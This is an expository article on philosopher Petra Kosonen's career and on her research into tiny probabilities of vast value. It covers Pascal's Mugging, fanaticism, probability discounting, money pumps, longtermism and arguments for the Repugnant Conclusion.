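# Petra Kosonen: career and work on tiny probabilities, population ethics and the far future

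## Training, posts and collaborators

Petra Kosonen is a philosopher who works on ethics and on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. As of June 2026, she was a postdoctoral fellow in philosophy at Stockholm University. Most of her work is about how much a tiny probability of enormous value should count in a decision. The answer affects how to compare populations of different sizes and whether the far future should outweigh the present in moral decisions.

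### The question

The best-known illustration of the problem is Pascal's Mugging. In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Kosonen credits the case to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who published it in 2009, and to earlier informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In the case, a stranger asks you for a small amount of money and promises in return to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but you can't be completely sure.

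Standard decision theory assesses the offer by its expected utility. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability, and the utility of an outcome is a number for how good or preferable it is. To get the expected utility of a prospect X, multiply the utility of each outcome o by its probability and add up the results:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) · u(o)

Expected utility theory then ranks one prospect at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as great.

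If a happy day is worth one unit of utility and losing the money costs you one unit, a thousand quadrillion happy days are worth 10^18 units. Paying then has the higher expected utility if the chance that the stranger is honest exceeds one in 10^18. If you think the chance is lower, the stranger can promise more. As long as you grant some fixed, nonzero chance that the stranger could deliver any finite amount of utility, some promise is big enough to make paying the better choice. You could avoid this result if your trust fell faster than the promises grew, but expected utility theory doesn't require this.

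In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, an introductory essay from 2025, Kosonen applies the same arithmetic to charity, comparing a charity that will certainly save one life with another that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten lives in expectation, and many people would be content to choose it. But a charity with a probability of 10^-26 of saving 10^27 lives also saves ten in expectation, and choosing it means letting one person die when it will almost certainly save no one.

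Philosophers use "fanaticism" as a technical term for the willingness to accept such trades. In the essay's definition, fanaticism is the view that for any finite amount of utility u and any probability p above zero, there is some larger utility U such that a chance p of U, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting u for certain. The definition includes a matching claim about bad outcomes. Kosonen uses the names "Probability Fanaticism" and "Expected Value Fanaticism" for the same view.

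One way out is probability discounting, which means ignoring sufficiently small probabilities when choosing. In its simplest version, you assume that very improbable outcomes will not happen and maximise expected utility over the rest. For example, someone with a discounting threshold of one in a million ignores every chance below that, so they give the mugger's promise no weight and keep the money. Probability discounting is unrelated to discounting the future, which means giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones.

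Another way to avoid paying the mugger is to bound utility, so that no outcome can be better than some ceiling or worse than some floor. Past a certain point, the mugger's larger promises then add almost nothing. But the ceiling has to be low enough, because with a very high one, a maximiser of expected utility may still pay.

The question becomes practically important with longtermism. In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) takes longtermism to be the view that our acts' expected influence on the value of the world depends mainly on their effects on the far future. The usual argument is that so many people might live later that even a tiny probability of changing how the future goes seems to outweigh all nearer effects. This looks uncomfortably like the mugger's reasoning in Pascal's mugging.

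The thesis considers two reasons why philosophers hold on to expected utility theory. One is the long-run argument. If a gamble is repeated many times, the average gain is overwhelmingly likely to be close to the expected utility of a single gamble, so maximising expected utility is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy overall.

Kosonen opens the thesis with a dialogue, "Pascal's Hell", that gives a counterexample to the long-run argument for maximising expected utility. Satan offers Pascal a coin toss. Heads brings bliss for humanity, and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Satan will repeat the offer every fifty years, up to about 20 million times, until the coin lands heads or someone refuses. The chance that it ever lands heads is one in Graham's number, which is far too large to write out in ordinary notation. But the prize is a million times Graham's number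 of happy planets, so accepting maximises expected utility, and Pascal accepts. Refusing is overwhelmingly likely to be the best policy, so Pascal should refuse according to the principle behind the long-run argument. Kosonen concludes that the argument works only given assumptions about which gambles will come along.

The other reason is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made famous. It shows that anyone whose preferences obey four axioms ranks prospects as if by expected utility:

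- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X with Z as the alternative is better than the same chance of Y with Z as the alternative.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y better than Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

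Each axiom sounds reasonable, but Kosonen points out that standard axiomatisations require bounded utility, so they don't support the unbounded utility that makes the mugger's argument so hard to resist. The thesis concludes from its survey that some intuitively compelling principle of rationality must be given up.

### Education and the doctorate

Kosonen studied at the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh before moving to Oxford, according to the Population Wellbeing Initiative's *People* listing. At Oxford she was a member of Worcester College and took a doctorate (DPhil) in philosophy. Her thesis is dated 5 July 2022, and she deposited it in the university's research archive that September.

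Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas supervised the thesis. Both were researchers at the Global Priorities Institute, where the University of Oxford listed Mogensen as assistant director and senior research fellow. Thomas also wrote "A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values" with Nick Beckstead, which is part of the same debate as the thesis and a source for several of the arguments about fanaticism that Kosonen later presented to general readers.

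Kosonen names four funders in the thesis. The Jenny and Antti Wihuri Foundation in Finland and the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research were the first to support the work. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, and the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, supported the later stages. In the acknowledgments, Kosonen also thanks the users of Manifold, a prediction market, who had put the chance of submission on time at 89% a month before the thesis date.

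The thesis consists of six independent papers and an introduction that sets out the rival views. In the first paper, Kosonen shows that combining bounded utility with an additive theory of value, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in people's lives, can lead one to favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

The second, shorter paper concerns states of the world that are possible but have zero probability. For example, a dart could land on any point of a board, but the probability that it lands on a given point is zero. Suppose two prospects differ only in that one gives a prize if the dart hits that point. The prospect with the prize is never worse and could turn out better, so a principle of dominance ranks it higher. Expected utility theory multiplies the prize by zero and ranks the two equal. Kosonen argues that the standard axiomatisations conflict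 with dominance in such cases.

The other four papers are about probability discounting. In one, Kosonen uses it to resolve a paradox in population ethics. Another compares ways of formulating it, and a third tests it against money pumps, in which a series of choices leads an agent to pay for something the agent could have kept for free. The last examines what discounting implies for the value of the far future. Kosonen is not simply an advocate of discounting, since the papers on formulation and money pumps consist largely of problems for it.

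### Posts since the doctorate

After Oxford, Kosonen took a postdoctoral fellowship in the Population Wellbeing Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin. CSDE's *Postdoctoral Scholar- University of Texas, Austin* (2022), which advertised a post there that October, describes the initiative as a network of researchers in demography, economics and the evaluation of long-term social welfare. Its research areas included population ethics, which explains why a philosopher would work in a centre for population research.

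The initiative announced the appointment while Kosonen was still finishing her thesis, so the post probably began in the second half of 2022. It lasted at least into 2023, when the working paper on the far future listed Austin as her affiliation. The essay on fanaticism still listed Austin when she posted a link to it on the discussion site LessWrong on 14 February 2025 (Kosonen 2025, *Introduction to Expected Value Fanaticism*). Author notes can lag behind a move, so that date is weak evidence of when the Austin post ended.

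Kosonen's next post was the fellowship at Stockholm University. In her profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm, she says her current project focuses on catastrophic risks, but she does not name the project or its leader.

Kosonen's postdoc at Stockholm University is very probably part of "Responding to catastrophic risk", a project led by the philosopher Orri Stefánsson. In July 2024 the university advertised a two-year postdoc on that project, starting on 1 January 2025 or at an agreed date. The university, type of post, subject and timing all fit. Stefánsson, like Kosonen, holds positions at both Stockholm University and the Institute for Futures Studies. No document connects Kosonen to the project by name, so this is an inference. If it is right and she started on the advertised date, the post runs to the end of 2026.

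The project has ethical, epistemological and decision-theoretic parts, and the advertisement asked the postdoctoral researcher to work with Stefánsson on at least one of them. In *Better decision making tools for an uncertain world*, a profile by the project's funder, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation, Stefánsson describes the difficulty of choosing when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can say how probable it is. In Pascal's Mugging, you can stipulate the probability and then ask what to do with it, but Stefánsson is also concerned with cases where there may be no trustworthy probability to stipulate.

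### Colleagues and the Global Priorities Institute

Researchers at the Global Priorities Institute supervised Kosonen's thesis, and the Institute issued her 2023 paper in its working paper series, which also took work from outside scholars. The Institute was an interdisciplinary research centre at Oxford that studied questions facing people who want to do the most good. It opened in 2018 and closed at the end of July 2025. The publication list in the Institute's *History of GPI* uses one symbol for staff and another for research affiliates, and Kosonen's name has neither.

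Kosonen belonged to the circle of young philosophers around the Institute. In *Papers in Population Ethics*, another Oxford thesis, Thornley (2023) compares the Institute's arrival to a philosophy factory opening next door, and thanks Kosonen, Tomi Francis, Johan Gustafsson and others. In her own acknowledgments, Kosonen thanks Francis, Gustafsson and Gustav Alexandrie for comments and discussions. Alexandrie held a predoctoral fellowship at the Institute and works on decision theory and social choice.

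Gustafsson, who became a co-author, specialized in money pumps and moral uncertainty. Gustafsson was a research scientist at Austin and also had a position at the Institute for Futures Studies. The Population Wellbeing Initiative listed two other philosophers whose work conflicts directly with Kosonen's. Jake Nebel devised the argument in population ethics that Kosonen tries to answer in the third paper of the thesis. Christian Tarsney has argued on the side of fanaticism in the article "Against anti-fanaticism".

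Stefánsson also criticizes discounting. In 2020, Stefánsson and Björn Lundgren published "Against the De Minimis principle", which argues against the idea that sufficiently small risks can be ignored. Kosonen cites it among the criticisms of the view. Much of Kosonen's career has therefore brought her into contact with people who doubt that ignoring small probabilities can work.

### Main publications

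Three papers from the thesis have close counterparts among Kosonen's separate publications. The main works to date are these:

- **2021, *Ethics*.** Kosonen (2021), in *Discounting small probabilities solves the intrapersonal addition paradox*, answers an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that some vast population of lives barely worth living is better than a large population of excellent lives.
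- **2022, University of Oxford.** The doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, runs to about 71,000 words.
- **2023, Global Priorities Institute Working Paper No. 1-2023.** In "Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future", Kosonen argues that probability discounting does not undermine longtermism.
- **2024, *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*.** "Probability Discounting and Money Pumps" examines whether people who ignore small probabilities are open to exploitation.
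- **2025, utilitarianism.net.** "Expected Value Fanaticism" is a guest essay for an online textbook on utilitarianism, and the easiest of these works to start with.
- **2025, Oxford University Press.** Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, a chapter in the collection *Essays on Longtermism*, ask whether the far future could matter most even for the well-being of people alive now.

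## Whether a tiny chance of enormous value should decide a choice

Anyone who wants to refuse the mugger has to give up an assumption. In *On two arguments for fanaticism* (2024), Russell describes two options, which are to deny that value grows without limit or to deny that the option with the highest expected value is always best. Kosonen therefore compares three main positions: accepting fanaticism, bounding utility, and ignoring small probabilities.

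### The case for fanaticism

The continuum argument for fanaticism uses small steps that each look sensible. Kosonen takes it from Beckstead and Thomas, who tell it as a series of offers from the devil. You have one year left to live. The devil offers to replace it with a 0.999 probability of ten happy years and immediate death otherwise. That seems worth taking. The next offer is a hundred years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each later offer multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

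If each trade is an improvement, you should take them all. After 50,000 trades, you have a chance of less than one in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years, and you almost certainly die at once. If you had stopped after ten trades, you would have had a better than 99% chance of living for ten billion years.

The argument needs only two principles, anti-timidity and transitivity. Under anti-timidity, a big enough increase in the payoff can make up for any tiny decrease in the probability of a good outcome. To resist the argument, you have to accept one of two claims that are hard to believe. Either at some point in the series no payoff, however large, could make up for losing a tenth of a percent of your chances, or a chain of improvements can leave you worse off.

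Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, adds further costs of avoiding the view. One is that your rankings come to depend on remote events that you can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. Another argument in Kosonen's essay, which draws on Wilkinson and Russell, turns this cost into a proof. It has two premises:

- Stochastic dominance: if, for every possible outcome, X is at least as likely as Y to yield something at least that good, then X is at least as good as Y. If X is also more likely to do so for some outcome, X is better.
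- Simple separability: uncertainty about distant places that you can't affect makes no difference to which of your prospects is better, at least when the prospects have finitely many possible outcomes.

Suppose Safe gives one happy life for certain, Risky gives a small chance of many, and the inhabitants of a distant planet face their own gamble. We can choose a distant gamble that makes Risky clearly better when we count the lives in both places. The table uses invented numbers to keep the example short. Risky has a 40% chance of four lives, and it pays off exactly when the distant planet gets none. Otherwise the distant planet gets one, two or three lives, with a 20% chance of each.

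| Total lives, both places | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plus the distant gamble | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Risky plus the distant gamble | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Both rows give at least a 20% chance of each total from one to four. They differ only in the remaining 20%, where the total is one life with Safe and four with Risky. So Risky plus the distant gamble is better by stochastic dominance, and Risky is better on its own by simple separability. The construction works however small Risky's chance is, as long as the distant gamble has enough steps and Risky's prize grows to match.

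### Results against fanaticism

The replies rely on the St Petersburg game. You flip a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips. Each possible prize adds one life to the expected value, which is therefore infinite.

A worse game always gives one life fewer, 2^n − 1, so the ordinary game is better by stochastic dominance. If separability holds for all prospects, including those with infinitely many outcomes, then two ordinary games, one on Earth and one far away, must be better than two worse games. But Russell found a way to link the coins so that both pairs give the same total. Both ordinary games depend on the same dime. The worse games depend on that dime and on one flip of a penny, which decides which planet gets a single life and which gets 2 × 2^n − 1. Each planet still faces the odds of the worse game, but together they get 2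 × 2^n lives, exactly as many as two ordinary games give. The pairs are then equally good, which contradicts separability.

In the thesis, Kosonen concludes that the argument from separability fails unless someone finds a reason to accept the principle only for finite prospects. The 2025 essay is more open to a repair, and considers restricting separability to probabilistically independent prospects, which rules out the linked coins. The restricted principle still leads to fanaticism if the distant gamble in the table is replaced with a different one. In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson defends an argument of this type against objections from Russell and Zachary Goodsell.

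Another result uses negative reflection, the principle that X is not better than Y if it is not better whatever the answer to some question turns out to be. By stochastic dominance, an improved game that pays 2^n + 1 lives is better than the ordinary game. But a fanatic ranks the ordinary game, before anyone plays it, above any finite number of lives. Whatever number the improved game yields, the fanatic would rather have the ordinary game, so by negative reflection the improved game is not better. A fanatic therefore has to reject either stochastic dominance or negative reflection.

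Dropping negative reflection leads to a money pump. Suppose you own the improved game. Once you know its result, you will pay $100 to swap that result for a new ordinary game. You can foresee this, so you pay $50 now to prevent the swap, even though you could have kept the improved game for free by refusing every offer.

All these results involve games with infinitely many possible prizes. Kosonen says it is debatable whether they are relevant to finite cases, and calls the dispute over fanaticism inconclusive. Infinite value may also cause practical problems for fanatics. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that, given minimal assumptions, fanaticism makes any chance of infinite value better than any certain finite good. Nobody can be certain that infinite value is unattainable, so fanatics should look for tiny differences in the chance of attaining it. Kosonen suggests that a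 fanatical philanthropist might accept Pascal's Wager and give a tenth of their income to the local church, mosque or synagogue.

### What bounding utility costs

Bounded utility is awkward in ethics because additional happy lives add almost nothing when total value is near the ceiling. Kosonen borrows an example from Beckstead and Thomas, in which you choose between two coin flips. The first leads either to a vast number of happy lives or to one person having a headache. The second leads either to far more happy lives or to two people having headaches. If the value of the happy lives is close enough to the ceiling in both cases, bounded utility implies that you should choose the first flip to avoid the risk of a second headache. Similarly, near the floor, a chance of one extra lollipop can outweigh an equal chance of a great many more miserable lives.

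The distant past can matter too. If humanity's past was great, the world's total value may already be near its upper limit, so even a huge benefit now adds little. A small chance of a modest benefit that comes only if the past was mediocre can therefore be better than a large chance of a huge benefit that comes only if the past was great.

### Ways of ignoring small probabilities

Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities in response to the St Petersburg game, which he had introduced in 1713. Later writers have set different thresholds for what counts as small. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day and a 37-year-old's. Bradley Monton, who has recently defended ignoring small probabilities, puts the threshold at about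 1 in 2 quadrillion but thinks each person may set their own, within reason.

Kosonen accepts that a personal probability threshold may be reasonable for someone's own preferences, but finds one less reasonable for judging which prospect is morally better. She also reports an objection from Beckstead and Thomas that applies wherever the threshold is set. If utility is unbounded, a chance just above the threshold can still outweigh any certain, finite good, and acting on that chance seems no less fanatical than acting on one just below the threshold. A vague threshold would reduce this problem somewhat.

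**Naive discounting**, the simple version described earlier, ignores improbable outcomes and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to one. The result depends on how finely you describe outcomes, because with enough detail every outcome is improbable and you ignore them all. Kosonen suggests treating outcomes as different only if the agent prefers one to the other. This mostly works, but it fails when every level of utility has zero probability, as when each point on a dartboard carries a different prize.

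Naive discounting also violates statewise dominance, which favours a prospect that is never worse and could turn out better. For example, a ticket with a negligible chance of $1,000,000 counts as no better than nothing. You could try to fix this by using ordinary expected utility to break ties. But Kosonen has a case with no tie to break. Let the threshold be 3%, and let utility equal dollars:

| Probability | 49% | 1% | 1% | 49% |
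|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ticket | $10 | $10 | $100 | $0 |
| Improved ticket | $10 | $100 | $100 | $0 |

The improved ticket is never worse than the plain one and sometimes better. But the chance of winning $100 is below the threshold with either ticket, so you ignore it. The plain ticket then has a 50/99 chance of $10, worth about $5.05, and the improved ticket has a 49/98 chance, worth $5, so you choose the plain ticket.

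Monton replies that expected utility theory violates dominance too, so the charge shouldn't count against discounting. Kosonen's paper on possible states of zero probability gives this reply some support. Suppose a coin is tossed infinitely many times. One prospect pays $10 if every toss lands heads, a second pays $1 if every toss lands heads, and a third costs you $10 for certain. Some philosophers would use dominance as a tiebreaker to rank the first prospect above the second, although both have zero expected utility. But then Continuity, a standard axiom, requires some gamble between the first and third prospects to be better than the second. No such gamble exists, because any chance of the loss makes the expected utility negative. Still, this conflict arises only at a probability of exactly zero, whereas the two tickets differ in a state with a 1% chance.

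**State discounting.** Here you ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes. This gets the two tickets right if you compare them directly and break ties by expected utility, but it can make preferences go round in a circle. Let the threshold be 2%, so that you ignore only chances below that, and draw a random number from 1 to 100:

| Prospect | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
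|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

When you compare X and Y, each pays the same on number 1 as on number 2, so the two numbers form a single state with a 2% chance. You don't ignore that state, and X is better, with an expected payoff of $20 against $10. When you compare Y and Z, number 1 is a separate state with a 1% chance. You ignore it, and Y is better, with $10 against $1. When you compare Z and X, numbers 1 and 2 are separate states, each with a 1% chance. You ignore both, and Z is better, with $1 against nothing. You therefore prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X.

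You can avoid circular preferences within a set of options by dividing up the states once for the whole set. But then adding Z changes your choice between X and Y, even though you would never pick Z. Or you can compare each prospect with the status quo, but this brings back the dominance violation in the two-ticket case.

Under **tail discounting**, you order the possible outcomes from worst to best, cut off probability equal to the threshold at each end, and maximise expected utility over the middle. If you again break ties by expected utility, this avoids the problems with describing outcomes, the dominance violations and the circle. But it doesn't always protect you from the mugger. If you already have more than a negligible chance of something as good as the mugger's prize, perhaps because you think heaven might exist, the prize is no longer in the tail.

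Cibinel's *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting* (2023) makes a related argument against discounting small probabilities in general, a view it names after Nicolaus Bernoulli. Cibinel argues that discounters need a way to tell which small probabilities to ignore, and that any way of doing this leads either to fanatical verdicts or to cyclic preferences.

### The Independence money pump

In *Probability discounting and money pumps*, Kosonen (2024) argues that people who ignore small probabilities violate Independence and can therefore be exploited. When a gamble is only one possible result of a larger gamble, all its probabilities shrink, and the chance of a prize that used to count can become small enough for them to ignore.

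To use invented numbers, suppose you ignore any chance below a threshold of 1 in 1,000. Option A gives you a 1 in 100 chance of 1,000,000 units of utility, and option B gives you one unit for certain. You prefer A, since its chance is above the threshold and its expected utility is 10,000 units. Now suppose you get the option you chose only if some event with a 1 in 100 chance happens. Your overall chance of winning A's prize is then 1 in 10,000, so you ignore it and value A at nothing. B still gives you a 1 in 100 chance of one unit, worth 0.01, so you now prefer B.

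A trader can profit from this:

1. You start with B, which you will get only if the event happens.
2. Before anyone knows whether it will happen, the trader offers to lock in B for a fee of 0.005 units, which you pay either way.
3. If you refuse and the event happens, the trader will offer to swap B for A.

You reason backwards from the later choice. If the event happens, you will take A, so refusing the lock-in now leaves you with a 1 in 10,000 chance of A's prize, which you treat as worthless. Locking in B is worth 0.01 minus the fee, so you pay. But you could have kept B for free by refusing both offers, which would have left you 0.005 units better off whatever happened. An expected utility maximiser would value the prospect you paid to avoid at 100 units.

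You might object that keeping B for free was never a real option, since you knew you would swap. Kosonen answers that the money pump is an argument against the preferences themselves, so you can't defend them by saying they left you no better choice.

She considers a separate money pump for Continuity less serious. In it, a discounter pays a fixed price to raise a probability from just below the threshold to just above it. The discounter makes a poor bargain but gets something for the money.

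### Ways out of the pump

Myopic choice means picking whatever looks best now, without considering what you will do later. A myopic agent refuses the lock-in, later swaps B for A, and pays nothing. Kosonen thinks it is irrational to ignore your own future choices, and she shows that myopic choice fails when the trader reverses the order. You start with the 1 in 100 chance of A and pay a small fee to change it to the same chance of B. If the event happens, you swap back to A, which leaves you with what you started with, minus the fee.

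Resolute choice means making a plan and sticking to it. You refuse the lock-in, resolve to keep B, and keep it. That is tolerable here because B is a good thing to have. But Kosonen builds another version of the pump around a gamble with a 49% chance of disaster and otherwise a barely positive outcome. You face the gamble only if some improbable event happens, and otherwise you get the barely positive outcome. If the event has a 1 in 500 chance, the overall chance of disaster is 0.00098, which is below a threshold of 1 in 1,000, so you ignore it.

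In this version, a resolute agent has to keep the gamble after the event has happened to avoid paying the trader, even though they could swap it for an outcome that is certain to be neither good nor bad. There is no limit to how terrible the disaster can be. Kosonen says that no reasonable theory recommends this choice, and concludes that discounting combined with resolute choice is untenable.

Arif Ahmed proposed self-regulation for money pumps that don't involve chance. It is the rule of avoiding options that your later preferences could turn into something you would now reject. Kosonen adapts it to plans, but it doesn't help you choose in the Independence pump, because you would reject both plans. If you refuse the lock-in, you end up with the chance of A that you now consider worthless, and if you accept, you pay for B when you could have it free.

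She also tries narrower rules. One forbids paying for a plan that you could keep for free, but in a version with three options it leads you to pay twice as much as necessary. Another forbids any plan that you could get for less money. This rule avoids that mistake, but a trader can evade it by slightly changing the probabilities. Kosonen also finds it arbitrary to rule out overpriced plans while allowing others that you would reject.

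Kosonen's strongest objection applies even if no trader takes the discounter's money. If discounters could commit, before the improbable event, to keeping the gamble with the 49% chance of disaster, they would do so, whether or not they accept resolute choice. She considers this irrational in itself. A defender could say that this only repeats the complaint about Independence, an objection she acknowledges in the thesis. But the case is hard to dismiss, because discounters would be binding themselves to a choice they would refuse if they faced it directly.

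The alternatives are also open to money pumps. Kosonen notes that agents with unbounded utility can be exploited whether or not they discount small probabilities, though the fanatic's pump above needs an infinite game and the discounter's needs only a few finite gambles. She also considers the view that you should ignore outcomes you know won't happen. Suppose you know that your lottery ticket won't match all seven numbers, but you don't know that it won't match five. If it did match five, you would no longer know that it hadn't matched all seven, so you would trade a modest prize for a chance at the jackpot. For now you ignore the jackpot, so you would pay in advance to prevent that trade.

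It may also be possible to accept fanaticism only in part. In *Saving Fanaticism*, Kowalczyk defends a version limited to rescue cases and argues that it is compatible with some forms of discounting.

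## When what is better for each person is not better overall

When a choice affects many people, each of them may face a risk small enough to ignore, even though the harm will almost certainly happen to somebody. Someone who ignores small probabilities can then think the choice is good for each person but bad for the group. This conflicts with Ex Ante Pareto, the principle that a choice is better overall if it gives some people better prospects and nobody worse ones. Kosonen uses the conflict to answer an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. She also finds that bounding utility leads to its own conflict.

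### Nebel's argument

The Repugnant Conclusion follows from total utilitarianism, the view that one population is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. Rejecting total utilitarianism may not be enough to avoid it, because Nebel (2019), in *An Intrapersonal Addition Paradox*, reaches the same conclusion from claims about what is good for a single person under risk. Nebel doesn't welcome the result and calls the argument a paradox rather than a proof.

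The first stage is about a couple who plan to conceive by injecting one sperm into one egg, so that only one child, Sally, could result. They have three options:

| Option | State 1 (extremely improbable) | State 2 (almost certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | Excellent life | Sally never exists |
| Mixed | Slightly better excellent life | Poor but worthwhile life |
| Sure | Mediocre life | Mediocre life |

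A mediocre life here is one barely worth living, and the poor life in Mixed is somewhat worse than that. The argument has three premises:

- **Probable Addition Principle:** a prospect is better for a person if it makes her better off in every state where she would have existed anyway, and gives her a life worth living in every other state. So Mixed is better for Sally than Gamble.
- **Minimal Prudence:** however good a life is, a small enough chance of it isn't worth the near certainty of a noticeably worse mediocre life. So Sure is better for Sally than Mixed.
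- **Transitivity:** Sure is therefore better for Sally than Gamble.

The Intrapersonal Repugnant Conclusion is that a guaranteed mediocre life is better for a person than a sufficiently small chance of an excellent one. Despite its name, this conclusion is not repugnant. The problem arises in the second stage, which moves from one person to a population.

To keep the numbers small, Nebel pretends that a one-in-three chance of an excellent life is already worse for a person than a certain mediocre life. Now compare three prospects. In the first, Ann has an excellent life and nobody else exists. In the second, a lottery picks Bob, Cat or Dan to have the excellent life, and the other two never exist. In the third, Bob, Cat and Dan all have mediocre lives. Four more premises connect them:

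- **Same-Number Equality:** two populations of the same size, with everyone at the same level of well-being, are equally good. It doesn't matter who has the excellent life.
- **Stochastic Indifference for Equal Risk:** if all the possible outcomes of two egalitarian prospects are equally good, so are the prospects. "Egalitarian" means that everyone who exists is equally well off and everyone who might exist has the same chances. So the lottery is as good as Ann's certain life.
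- **Weak Pareto for Equal Risk:** if one egalitarian prospect is better than another for each person who might exist in either, it is better overall. So three mediocre lives are better than the lottery.
- **Certainty Equivalence:** when two prospects each guarantee an outcome, the better prospect is the one with the better outcome.

It follows that three mediocre lives are better than Ann's excellent one. A more realistic probability only requires a larger population. If the chance has to be as low as one in a million, ten quadrillion mediocre lives are better than ten billion excellent ones.

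Weak Pareto for Equal Risk is a restricted version of Ex Ante Pareto, and Nebel defends it by induction. If only one person might exist, whatever is better for that person is better overall. Adding another person for whom the same prospect is also better introduces no inequality or trade-off between people, so it is hard to see how this could reverse the verdict. So if the principle holds for any given number of people, it should hold for one more.

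### How small chances add up

In her 2021 article, Kosonen grants the first stage and rejects the induction. One more person can reverse the verdict, because small chances accumulate.

Suppose many couples are in the position of Sally's parents. To use invented numbers, each gamble has an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing an excellent life, and you ignore any chance below 1 in 100,000. Then Sure is better for each child. If ten couples gamble, the chance of at least one excellent life is just under 1 in 100,000, so you still ignore it, but if eleven do, it is above the threshold and you have to count it.

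Whether the eleven gambles are better overall depends on what an excellent life is worth. Kosonen relies on a principle she calls Risky Non-Repugnance, under which a chance of at least one excellent life, if the chance is large enough to count, is better than any number of certain mediocre lives. Given this principle, Weak Pareto holds for ten children and fails for eleven. She notes that the chances in Nebel's lottery are not independent, since somebody is certain to get the excellent life. But this only widens the gap between each person's chance of an excellent life and the chance that someone gets one.

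The same thing happens with harms. In a case Kosonen calls Celebratory Gunfire, someone shoots into the air in a crowded area. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person has a negligible chance of being hit by the falling bullet, but someone will probably be hit. She gives no figures. With invented ones, suppose a million people each run an independent one-in-a-million risk, and the threshold is again 1 in 100,000. Each person's risk is negligible, but the chance that at least one person is hit is

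1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

For a discounter, shooting is better for each person but worse overall. If discounters kept Ex Ante Pareto, they would have to permit terrible harms for trivial benefits, so Kosonen concludes that they should give it up. The case gives people who don't discount less reason to give it up. At its full weight, a one-in-a-million risk of serious injury may well outweigh a few seconds of excitement, in which case shooting isn't better for each person.

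Discounting also doesn't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion by itself. A total utilitarian who ignores small probabilities still prefers a large enough population of mediocre lives to a population of excellent lives when both are certain. To reject the conclusion, you need a further view about the value of excellent lives, such as Risky Non-Repugnance.

That principle is hard to accept if the threshold is very low. With a threshold of one in a trillion, a one-in-a-trillion chance of a single excellent life is better than any number of certain mediocre lives. Kosonen replies that this sounds less strange if the inferior lives last ten seconds and contain only a faint pleasant feeling. She adds that the alternatives have worse implications. Maximising expected total well-being requires giving up any number of certain excellent lives for a prospect that guarantees many terrible lives and adds a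 small chance of enough lives that are barely good.

### Barrington's Preposterous Conclusion

In *Superiority Discounting Implies the Preposterous Conclusion*, Barrington (2022) argues against combining discounting with the view that great lives take priority over all lesser ones. Barrington starts from Kosonen's comparison between a small chance of a great life and a guaranteed mediocre one, then changes it in small steps that never alter the discounter's preference. The table shows the final version for one person. A life at level 80 or above is great, 100 is heaven and −100 is hell. The discounting threshold is one in a million.

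| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 99.9%, split among a million states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble | −100 | 80 | −100 |
| Sure | Just under 80 | Just under 80 | 100 |

Each of the million states in the last column has a probability just below the threshold, so the discounter ignores them all. Their payoffs differ slightly, so the discounter can't merge them into a single state. In the states that remain, only Gamble offers a great life. The discounter therefore chooses Gamble, which leads to hell with 99.9999% probability, over an option that almost certainly leads to heaven. The Preposterous Conclusion is the same preference for an arbitrarily large population.

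Ignoring states one at a time causes part of the problem. Barrington grants in a footnote that a theory concerned with a prospect's total chance of a great life would avoid these cases, though its details would need working out. Tail discounting seems to be such a theory. It would cut off only one in a million of the 99.9% chance of heaven. It would also cut off Gamble's single chance of a great life, so it would favour Sure.

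But the priority for great lives also causes problems under tail discounting. If Gamble offered a three-in-a-million chance of a great life and otherwise hell, some of that chance would remain after discounting. Someone who puts great lives first would still choose Gamble over a guaranteed life just below level 80.

Kosonen could give up this priority. She mentions a weaker view on which the total value of mediocre lives approaches a ceiling, so that enough excellent lives are better than any number of mediocre ones. That view doesn't require disregarding hell. It also seems to be enough to answer Nebel's lottery, where the excellent lives are certain to exist. Barrington's objection is therefore a serious one to Risky Non-Repugnance, but it doesn't save the induction that Nebel uses to defend Weak Pareto.

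### Francis's argument without Probable Addition

You might prefer to reject the Probable Addition Principle before giving up Weak Pareto, because that principle fits badly with the common view that existing can't be better or worse for someone than never existing. But Francis (2023), in *Intrapersonal Arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion*, shows that the Repugnant Conclusion still follows if we replace the Probable Addition Principle with the Conditional Value Principle and use slightly stronger versions of some of Nebel's other premises. The Conditional Value Principle says that a prospect on which you would have a good life if you existed is better for you than one on which you would have a bad life if you existed.

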